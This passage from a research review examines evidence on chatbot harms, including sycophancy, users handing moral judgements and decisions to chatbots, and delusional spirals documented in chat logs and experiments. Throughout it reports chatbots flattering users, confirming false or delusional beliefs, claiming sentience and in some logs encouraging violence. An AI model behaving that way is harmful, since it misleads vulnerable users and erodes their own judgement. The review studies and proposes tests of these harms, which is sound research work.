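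Finding such an effect requires comparing rates in very large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk of psychosis, a study would have to follow about 88,000 heavy users and as many similar non-users for a year. For a 10% increase, it would need over six million people in each group. In a four-week trial with 1,000 people, the expected number of new cases is 0.02, so such a trial can't test this claim. This is the best argument for Morrin and colleagues' proposal to collect clinicians' reports, ask patients to donate their transcripts and link both to health records. Without large linked datasets, we will know least about whether chatbots cause the most serious illnesses.

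### Is this another unfounded alarm?

Masley uses base rates to argue that stories of AI-induced delusion are nothing to worry about, because chatbots are only a new setting in which an existing illness appears. By a rough estimate, one person in 444 is especially prone to religious delusions, so a billion chatbot users include about 2.25 million such people. If 10,000 users have come to believe that a chatbot is God, as press reports might suggest, that is less than half a percent of those already at risk. By the same reasoning, it would not be surprising if thousands of YouTube users thought God spoke to them through its recommendations.

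Earlier alarms about novels, comic books and television strengthen the argument. The closest comparison is the dispute over social media and teenagers, which remains unresolved after more than a decade. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, among others, argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Critics answer that the correlations are small and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

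The argument about the harms of social media has lasted so long largely because researchers had to rely on people who chose how much to use it, with few comparison groups and short trials. Chatbot research could easily have the same limitations. If it does, a lack of agreement in 2036 would be poor evidence that chatbots are safe, or that concern about them was just the usual worry about a new medium.

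The comparison with social media also depends on what counts as illness. Astral Codex Ten suggests that nobody diagnosed "social media psychosis" when the QAnon conspiracy theory spread online partly because psychiatrists generally don't treat a belief as a delusion if many people share it. A website that persuades a thousand people of the same strange theory therefore produces no patients, while a chatbot that helps a thousand people each develop a different theory might produce a thousand. This convention could explain some of the apparent difference between the technologies, and it could make social media look less harmful than it is.

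Masley is right that a collection of stories can't establish a cause when so many cases would occur anyway. But the same calculation can't rule out an effect from chatbots, because a doubled risk among heavy users would produce the same kind of stories. Masley attributes a surge of reports in April and May 2025 to a doubling of ChatGPT's users around that time. OpenAI also released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April, although it withdrew the update within days. The timing fits either explanation, and only the number of cases per user could help distinguish them.

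The post's claim that ChatGPT endorses wild ideas only after a lot of "wrestling" is less well supported. In sycophancy tests, users often win a chatbot's agreement merely by expressing a belief. Masley is right that searching for a conspiracy theory on Google leads to similar material, but a search engine doesn't usually reply to each new elaboration of the theory. The question of change is whether those replies matter, and Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle is a small piece of experimental evidence that they do. Masley also objects that safeguards treat adults like children. That is a fair concern about policy, but a harm can be real without justifying a particular restriction.

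AI companies could run a better test than any outside researcher. When OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's default model with a less sycophantic one, it could give the new version to a random group of users a few months early and compare how many in each group show signs of psychosis or mania. Pre-existing illness would be equally common in both groups, so it could not explain a difference. About 0.07% of users show these signs, and detecting a 10% drop in that share would take about two million users per group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's billion users. If the share stayed the same in both groups month after month, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that sycophancy drives these episodes. The main weakness is that users might also learn to hide strange ideas from a more critical model, so the company would need to ask some users, or their doctors, how the users were doing.

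## Handing over moral judgements and personal decisions

Letting a chatbot judge or act for people is harmful when it leads them to judge or act in ways that don't express their own values. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister for missing their father's funeral. It calls the sister toxic and recommends cutting contact, and the woman does so. If she normally puts family before grievances, and would have phoned her sister within a week after thinking it over alone, the decision isn't really hers. If she would have cut contact anyway, she has lost little. This harm is hard to study because the transcript could be the same in both cases.

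### Advice, deference and persuasion

Most advice does not weaken a person's own judgement, because they can compare it with what they know and care about, and can reject it. Persuasion may change what someone cares about, but an honest argument leaves them with reasons they can reconsider later. For example, a chatbot might turn a man against eating meat by describing how farms work, and he can think through that description again. But if it tells him every evening which of his friends are good people, and he stops asking himself, he has only its verdicts and no reasons to reconsider.

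Deference to an expert is harder to separate, because a patient who takes a blood pressure drug on a doctor's word hasn't weighed the evidence either. That is usually sensible. The doctor knows more about drugs, and the patient still chooses the goal, such as living longer without much discomfort. The doctor would overstep by deciding for the patient that an extra year of life is worth constant nausea. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use medicine to explain why influence over someone's choices is not yet a harm. A doctor controls the prescription and shapes how the patient understands the illness, so the patient's wishes could easily lose out. Whether they do depends on how the doctor behaves, and doctors' ethical training exists partly to protect them. (Mrinank Sharma, the first author, also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.)

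A chatbot that drafts a message to someone's partner can help them express their own judgement or can replace it. If a man can't find the words to write to his girlfriend after an argument, and the chatbot's draft expresses what he means, he has used it much as he might use a greeting card. But if the draft contains an ultimatum he would never have given, and he sends it because it sounds confident, his action no longer matches his values. Reading the draft carefully protects him only if he already knows what he wants to say, and people often work that out by writing the message.

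Some users want somebody to tell them what to do. Sharma and colleagues don't treat this as a harm in itself, since children defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which the other person has authority. Handing over a decision can even express a person's values, as when a father lets a chatbot plan the week's dinners so he can spend the evening with his children. The risk is greater for a decision like whether to have children, which depends on values the chatbot doesn't know.

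### Searching 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, which researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions released in January 2026, is the largest study of this harm. It describes people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't match their values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince them that the forest is scrubland (reality distortion). It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they don't hold that view (value judgement distortion). Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time (action distortion).

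Handing over one's judgement covers the second and third of these. The first is a matter of false belief, which can be hard to separate from handing over judgement. For example, calling a husband a narcissist is partly a factual diagnosis and partly a moral verdict.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. It also recorded four "amplifying factors", which are not harms but might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, relying on it to get through the day, and being in a vulnerable state such as a crisis. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, in four steps:

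1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each distortion and each amplifying factor. If the potential for a distortion was at least moderate, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as expressions of regret.
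3. Opus 4.5 summarised what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

The table shows the results as shares of all conversations. The figures for moderate or severe potential come from the number of conversations the researchers grouped, and some of the severe figures come from the rounded rates in Anthropic's summary.

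| Distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 0.05% | 0.5% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.02% | 0.9% | 0.018% |

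In the paper's example of 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.018% would mean 18,000 conversations a day with signs of actual action distortion. Personal topics carry much more of the risk than software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations and almost none of the potential for distortion. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, though a chart in Anthropic's summary puts that figure at about 9.5%. The same summary shows signs of actual distortion in about 0.57% of relationship conversations, or one in 175.

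Potential distortion led to actual distortion much less often for actions than for beliefs. Signs of actual distortion appeared in about 10% of conversations with at least moderate potential for reality distortion, but in only about 2% of those with comparable potential for action distortion. The gap could mean that people usually keep control of what they do. It could also arise because regret over an action is less likely to appear in a transcript. A user can say "you've opened my eyes" straight away, but has to send a message, regret it and return to the chat before the transcript can show the regret.

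Severe vulnerability was the most common amplifying factor, appearing in about one conversation in 300. Severe attachment appeared in one in 1,200, severe dependence in one in 2,500, and severe deference to Claude as an authority in one in 3,900. In the last group, some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Conversations with more severe factors generally had more disempowerment potential and more signs of actual distortion. This is only a correlation, and the same model rated the factors and the outcomes from the same text, so an alarming-sounding conversation might have received high ratings on everything.

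The ratings are less precise than the decimals suggest. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is an easy standard with only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say the results show broad patterns rather than precise estimates. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several newer models have since replaced.

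### Users ask for verdicts, and like them

In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion, users almost always asked Claude to judge whether they were wrong, whether a partner loved them, or whether something counted as manipulation. Claude often answered by judging the character of someone who wasn't there, using words such as "toxic" or "gaslighting". For action distortion, the most common pattern was that Claude wrote a complete script for the user. Some users asked fifty or a hundred times in one conversation what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying.

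Users seldom objected, though they objected more to scripts than to moral verdicts. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because the study rated a conversation as more severe if the user handed over more, so we would expect few objections in the severe cases. Still, the pattern supports Anthropic's conclusion that the problem comes from "people voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude obliging them. If so, a less sycophantic chatbot would solve only part of the problem, because a frank chatbot that told a user her sister was in the right would still be deciding the matter for her.

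Sycophancy played a larger part in reality distortion. The most common mechanism was validating what the user already believed, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. These conversations usually escalated as the user built on each confirmation, while conversations about values and actions mostly stayed at the same level. This matters for whether handing over judgement is a systemic harm, because if it does build up, it probably does so across many conversations, and the study examined each one separately.

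To look further back, the team analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues offer several other possible explanations. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. They may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about as the models improved, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer and then fell by the end of the period.

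Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, for all three distortions. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a value judgement or action had actually been distorted. (The rated conversations therefore included such signs for value judgements, although the December sample contained none.) Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. The high ratings may suggest that people enjoy giving up control, but inferring from the low ratings that they later regret it is nearly circular, because one of the main signs of actual distortion was the user saying that they regretted it.

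Preference training rewards answers that people rate highly, so users' approval of chatbots that take over their decisions could lead companies to train more chatbots to do so. Researchers tested this with a preference model trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a chatbot to take over, kept the 360 that did so most effectively, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. When they picked the preference model's top-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, the rate of disempowering replies changed little. This gives little reason to think that training with this preference model would make the problem worse, but it wouldn't correct a chatbot that already took over decisions. The model that judged which replies were disempowering was also inconsistent, and sometimes judged otherwise identical advice differently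 because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

### How readily people follow the advice

Chatbots can displace people's values only if people act on what chatbots tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The rate was still above 60% for high-stakes advice.

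In a control group that talked with the chatbot about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice. The 16-point difference is a better guide to the effect of discussing a personal problem than the 75.6% alone. Some people may also have misremembered, or said yes because it seemed polite.

People who follow a chatbot's advice haven't necessarily handed over their judgement. Someone may take its suggestion to see a physiotherapist because they had been meaning to go for months. But Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't just approving existing plans. The researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, so something else about those conversations might explain the finding.

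People also seem to pay attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few participants adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This is evidence against the idea that people accept whatever verdict they get, but a chatbot can easily produce a good justification for a bad verdict. Outside experiments, people may also choose to ask for advice when they are tired or upset and least inclined to check the reasoning.

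### Experiments on personal conflicts

The best-known evidence that a chatbot's advice changes people's judgement comes from a Stanford study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which comprised three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person who had posted about one of four disputes on Reddit. Reddit users had blamed that person, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

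The table shows how endorsement changed the answers, in points on a seven-point scale, compared with criticism.

| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 |

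These effects are large for a single conversation, though they were about half as large, or less, for real conflicts as for imagined ones. People know more about their own quarrels and may have settled on a view years ago. Changing the reply's tone or telling people it came from an AI made no significant difference to either outcome. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

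Flattering advice can be hard to recognise because it often sounds neutral. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. In the experiments, people often described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to it. The published paper concludes that "almost anyone" can be susceptible.

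Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because in their tests people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't establish whether one chatbot inflated people's confidence or the other deflated it by criticising them. The team also had no group without a chatbot. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, they accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people expect more agreement from some kinds of adviser than from others.

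The experiments also measured willingness to apologise, which is different from acting on one's own values. Someone who believes in standing their ground may have been truer to their values after the flattery, and the critical chatbot may have led some people to make apologies they didn't mean. Most people probably value their relationships, so the results are worrying, but the study didn't record what participants valued beforehand.

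### Contrary results from 2026

One follow-up did include a neutral chatbot, and found less. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report an experiment with 1,099 people who discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not increased blame of the other person or reduced people's willingness to see that person's side. Cheng was one of the authors, so a rival team's wish to find nothing can't explain the result. Blame and perspective-taking are not quite what the Stanford experiments measured, but they are close enough to suggest that criticism produced some of the earlier difference. (Lujain Ibrahim also led the study of warm chatbots.)

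The same paper includes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, which is the best available test of whether the effect builds up. People in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy approval could do harm. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. But they were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble at the end. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly during the trial. This is decent evidence against a rapid build-up of overconfidence, though three weeks is short compared with how long people use chatbots.

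A broader challenge comes from economics. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking with an ordinary one, or after talking with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

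The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The extra sycophantic version brought them together less, but it didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. People probably converged because they learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. Their accuracy on tasks with a right answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

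This is strong evidence against the idea that an agreeable chatbot generally pushes people further towards whatever they already wanted. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people hand over their judgement to chatbots, and could even support it. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so if generous and stingy people both move towards the middle after consulting a chatbot, they may have learned something relevant or they may have adopted its view of fairness. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between objective and subjective tasks, and people in both felt surer that they had made the best decision for themselves. That favours the explanation that they learned something, but people also felt surer after the flattery in Cheng's study.

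The studies also seem to conflict on how much flattery people want. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 54.6% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic chatbot to a neutral and a challenging one, mostly because they felt it understood them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like roughly the amount of agreement that chatbots already offer. If so, companies have little commercial reason to increase or reduce it.

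Some AI companies are reducing sycophancy. Anthropic examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). The advice is therefore least reliable on some questions that depend heavily on values.

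### Whether anyone can see authentic values

One remaining objection to *Who's in Charge?* is that nobody can identify a person's authentic values from a transcript. A user who asks Claude to write a harsh message to her ex-husband may be abandoning her values or finally acting on them. She may also have started with no settled view and formed one during the conversation, in which case there was no earlier view to distort.

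Sharma and colleagues accept the first part of the objection, which is why they measure potential. They say each person has to discover their own values, meaning lasting principles that guide them across many situations, so a passing wish to be cruel wouldn't count. They also argue that regret can reveal a mismatch even when the values themselves stay hidden. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

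The reply works better for the claim that some conversations carry a risk than for the claim that people are losing touch with their values, because regret can overstate or understate that harm. People regret honest messages that end badly, and they regret texts they wrote themselves late at night. Unless we know how often people regret messages they wrote without help, we can't say whether Claude's drafts lead to more regret or less. Sharma and colleagues treat their figures as a probable minimum, because a person may never notice the distortion, or may notice it and not tell the chatbot. Both reasons are fair, but if regret counts as evidence of harm and contentment doesn't count against it, no transcript could ever show that the claim is wrong.

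Asking people about their values beforehand would avoid much of this difficulty. Before someone consults a chatbot about a job offer, a researcher could ask them to rank pay, free time, security and interesting work, and to say how sure they are. If they rank pay last but then take the best-paid job, the researcher could explain how the conversation went and ask whether they stand by the ranking their choice implies. Someone who was persuaded can usually say why they changed their mind, while someone who handed over the decision may only be able to say that the chatbot recommended it.

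### What would refute the claim

A trial could test the claim with people who have a real decision to make within the next month. Researchers would record participants' values, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that gives verdicts, a chatbot that asks questions and sets out options, or no chatbot. Six months later, the researchers would ask all participants whether the decision reflected what they care about and whether they regretted it. If 15% of people without a chatbot regretted their decision, the trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% in a chatbot group.

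The claim would be seriously weakened if people's stated values predicted their decisions as well with the chatbot that gives verdicts as with the one that doesn't, and people regretted no more of their decisions with the first. If people often followed verdicts that matched their values, the chatbot would just be a good adviser. If regret rose equally with both chatbots, the cause would have to be something other than the verdicts, perhaps the time spent dwelling on the problem.

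Researchers could test whether people hand over more of their judgement over time by occasionally giving regular users advice that plainly conflicts with values they have stated, on small matters where a mistake would do no damage. Suppose users rejected 80% of this advice in the first week. If they still rejected 80% after a year, handing over judgement might harm people now and then, but it would not be a systemic harm. A fall to 50% would support the claim that the harm is systemic, provided that people who used a chatbot only for technical work and received the same test advice showed no similar fall.

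## Reinforcement of false beliefs

In a delusional spiral, a chatbot keeps confirming a false belief and the user grows surer of it. One of the best-documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, which Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* in August 2025. That May, Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he contacted government agencies to warn them. He asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and it kept assuring him that it was. He gave up the belief after describing the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

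### What counts as a spiral

In a spiral, the user keeps returning to a false belief and the chatbot helps explain away evidence against it. By contrast, if a chatbot wrongly tells a tourist that a museum opens on Mondays, the tourist stops believing it when they find the door locked. Reported cases of spirals often begin with practical questions and move on to personal ones, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review. The change usually takes days or weeks, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that there is rarely a single tipping point.

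People with psychosis can also make a chatbot the theme of a delusion that would have existed without it. Psychiatrists have described delusions about technology since at least 1919, when one wrote about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them. In the American hospital records that Bergson and colleagues searched, 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, the same as the number of patients whose psychosis was apparently worsened by chatbot use.

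In a transcript, deliberate role-play can look the same as a delusional spiral. A user who is role-playing knows the story is fiction, but this can change partway through. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, describes a person who began by writing stories with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A useful sign that a user believes the story is that they act on it outside the chat, as Brooks did when he contacted the agencies.

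### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

Newspapers often call these cases "AI psychosis", but no diagnostic manual lists such an illness. Psychosis is a syndrome that can include delusions, hallucinations, disorganised thought and difficulty functioning, but many reported cases seem to involve only delusions. (Hallucinations here are clinical ones, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking, not a chatbot's false statements.) *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, says the term describes symptoms that began or worsened around the time of chatbot use.

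Patients who fit the description of "AI psychosis" have received various diagnoses. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently been worsened by chatbot use, eight had unspecified psychosis, seven had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. The term therefore describes the circumstances of the illness rather than a diagnosis. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" (UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions", which names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis.

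### The argument

The case that chatbots do harm in this way has four premises:

1. Chatbots often endorse doubtful beliefs.
2. Endorsement makes users more confident in those beliefs.
3. More confident users draw stronger endorsement.
4. Some people come to harm as a result who would otherwise have been well.

Tests of sycophancy give good evidence that chatbots endorse doubtful beliefs, although the rate varies between models and has been falling. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes users more confident in those beliefs. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, confirming examples made people surer of wrong guesses within minutes. But in Ibrahim's three-week trial, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than those who used a neutral one.

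The process becomes a spiral because the user's growing confidence draws further endorsement from the chatbot. Without this feedback, the user's confidence might rise a little and then level off. The Bayesian model shows that such a loop could mislead even an ideal reasoner. The hardest claim to test is that the process harms people who would otherwise have been well.

### A feedback loop between user and chatbot

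*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), written by psychiatrists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper treats a chatbot as playing the part of someone who has beliefs, without assuming that it has any.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are excluding him, and tells a chatbot about a meeting he wasn't invited to. The chatbot, which tends to validate users, replies that his feelings make sense and that the pattern sounds deliberate. He takes this as a second opinion, because people generally favour information that fits what they already think and the reply sounds confident and impartial. The next day he notices a silence when he enters the kitchen, and tells the chatbot about that too. Its context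 now includes both incidents and its own earlier endorsement, so it is more likely to treat the exclusion as fact.

Attachment adds a second feedback loop. As the man comes to feel that the chatbot understands him, he becomes less sceptical of its replies and spends less time with people. He no longer asks his colleagues about the meeting, though one of them could have told him it was about a budget he has nothing to do with.

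Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be strongest in people with certain vulnerabilities. Many people with psychosis form confident beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them. They also speculate that the unusual language of psychosis or mania could make chatbots behave oddly, because such language is rare in their training data.

To test the idea, the group simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about an upsetting event at work, with GPT-4o mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users began with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is reasonable evidence that a chatbot becomes more paranoid with a paranoid user, but very weak evidence that people become more paranoid with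 a paranoid chatbot, because the users were simulated. The paper calls many aspects of its proposal speculative and says that nobody knows how common the loop is.

Other accounts put more weight on the person's circumstances. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) treats the chatbot as a new source of stress acting on an existing predisposition to psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with both sycophancy and hallucination. The accounts overlap but could imply different remedies. If the harm comes mainly from the chatbot's agreement, a more critical chatbot should prevent most cases. Such a chatbot could still be nearly as dangerous if the harm comes mainly from stress and lost sleep and it keeps a vulnerable person up all night.

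### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, made the most detailed study of real spirals. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they collected chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group whose founder says it has received 350 cases (Futurism). Journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was 82, because a minority of long conversations contain most of the messages.

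The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, and reduced these to 28. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

Three researchers checked the model by independently labelling each of 560 messages. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.613, and the model agreed with their majority view at 0.566. Agreement was moderate overall but varied a lot between codes. The model's kappa was just 0.08 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82 of 133. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts.

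In 19 chat logs, 15.5% of users' messages contained delusional content, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and in nine, users and chatbots discussed whether the AI was sentient. In four, the users thought they had supernatural powers. One man who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

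The March 2026 version of the paper gives conflicting values for two important figures. The share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy is more than 80% in the introduction but more than 70% in the chart. The share of replies to users' violent thoughts in which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence is 17% in the text but 33.3% in the chart. The team's later summary, which cites the published conference paper, gives more than 70% and 33.3%, so these are the better figures. The 17% may mistakenly be the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence, which was 16.7%.

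The sycophancy figure also needs careful interpretation because it includes replies that summarise what the user has just said to signal understanding, as good counsellors do. These replies made up 36.3% of chatbot messages. The responses to violent thoughts are more alarming, even though they come from a small number of messages, because a chatbot has no good reason to encourage someone who talks of killing people.

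After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Affection and claims of sentience may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to bring up love or consciousness. The analysis adjusted for how far into the conversation each message came, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

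### What 19 users without a comparison group can't show

The study included only people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so it can't be used to estimate how common spirals are or how often heavy chatbot use leads to one. Studies of ordinary conversation logs are better for that, and they find severe distortion of beliefs in well under one conversation in a thousand.

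Without a comparison group, researchers also cannot tell which behaviours are specific to spirals. In more than a third of their messages, chatbots ascribed grand significance to these users. Researchers could compare that rate with the rate in 20,000 messages each from novelists, programmers and lonely people who had used GPT-4o heavily without becoming deluded. If the chatbot had told them they were brilliant just as often, flattery alone could not explain why only some people spiral. If it had done so a tenth as often, the evidence that flattery contributes to spirals would be much stronger, although deluded users might still have prompted more of it.

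The logs also can't rule out that some of the 19 users would have developed the same delusions without a chatbot, using a notebook or an internet forum. The researchers had no official diagnoses or records of how the users' mental health developed, and only four users gave their age and sex.

### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

A chatbot that only echoed a user's delusions would produce alarming transcripts without making the user worse. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish echoing from influence, using what appear to be the same 19 users' logs. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then tested whether the chatbot's earlier endorsements helped predict whether the user's next message would endorse one, after controlling for the user's own earlier messages.

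In the researchers' statistical model, every delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional. This effect fades with each turn, but the effects of several messages close together add up. The researchers estimated separately how much the user and the chatbot each influenced the other's later messages and their own. A version of the model in which the chatbot had no effect on the user fitted the data far worse.

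| Influence | Turns for one message's influence to halve | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Messages with odds raised at least 1.65 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 | 47% |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 | 28% |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 | 30% |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 | 13% |

Users had a strong but very brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots' effect on users faded more slowly. The largest overall effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later replies. On these estimates, if a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, the combined influence on its next reply would be about 4.2 times that of a single endorsement. The combined influence on the user would be only 1.7 times that of a single endorsement, because a chatbot's effect on the user fades faster than its effect on itself.

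This fits how chatbots work, since each reply depends partly on the earlier ones. It also fits a *New York Times* test in which Hill and Freedman gave parts of Brooks's ChatGPT transcript to Gemini and Claude to continue. Both carried on much as ChatGPT had, even though Gemini had dismissed the theory when Brooks described it in a fresh conversation. If the pattern holds generally, starting a new chat might help a user more than arguing in the old one, unless the chatbot's memory features carry the theory across. Safety tests should also check whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion.

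The evidence that chatbots influence users is weaker than the statistical model's good fit suggests, because one message can predict another without causing it. If a user is becoming manic over the course of an evening, or the conversation has turned to a delusional subject, both sides' messages may become more delusional together. The labels may also exaggerate the connection. The model that assigned them was given the three preceding messages each time, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have affected how it labelled the user's next message.

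Errors in the labels matter less for the overall rates. Judged against the researchers' majority view, 67% of the user messages that the model flagged as delusional were delusional, and the model flagged 80% of all delusional user messages. If the same error rates held throughout, the true share of delusional messages would be about 13% for users instead of the reported 15.3%, and about 26% for chatbots instead of 28.6%. On these estimates, chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did. This suggests that they did more than echo users, but it also falls short of proof, because a chatbot that restates each of a user's claims at length could produce the same figures.

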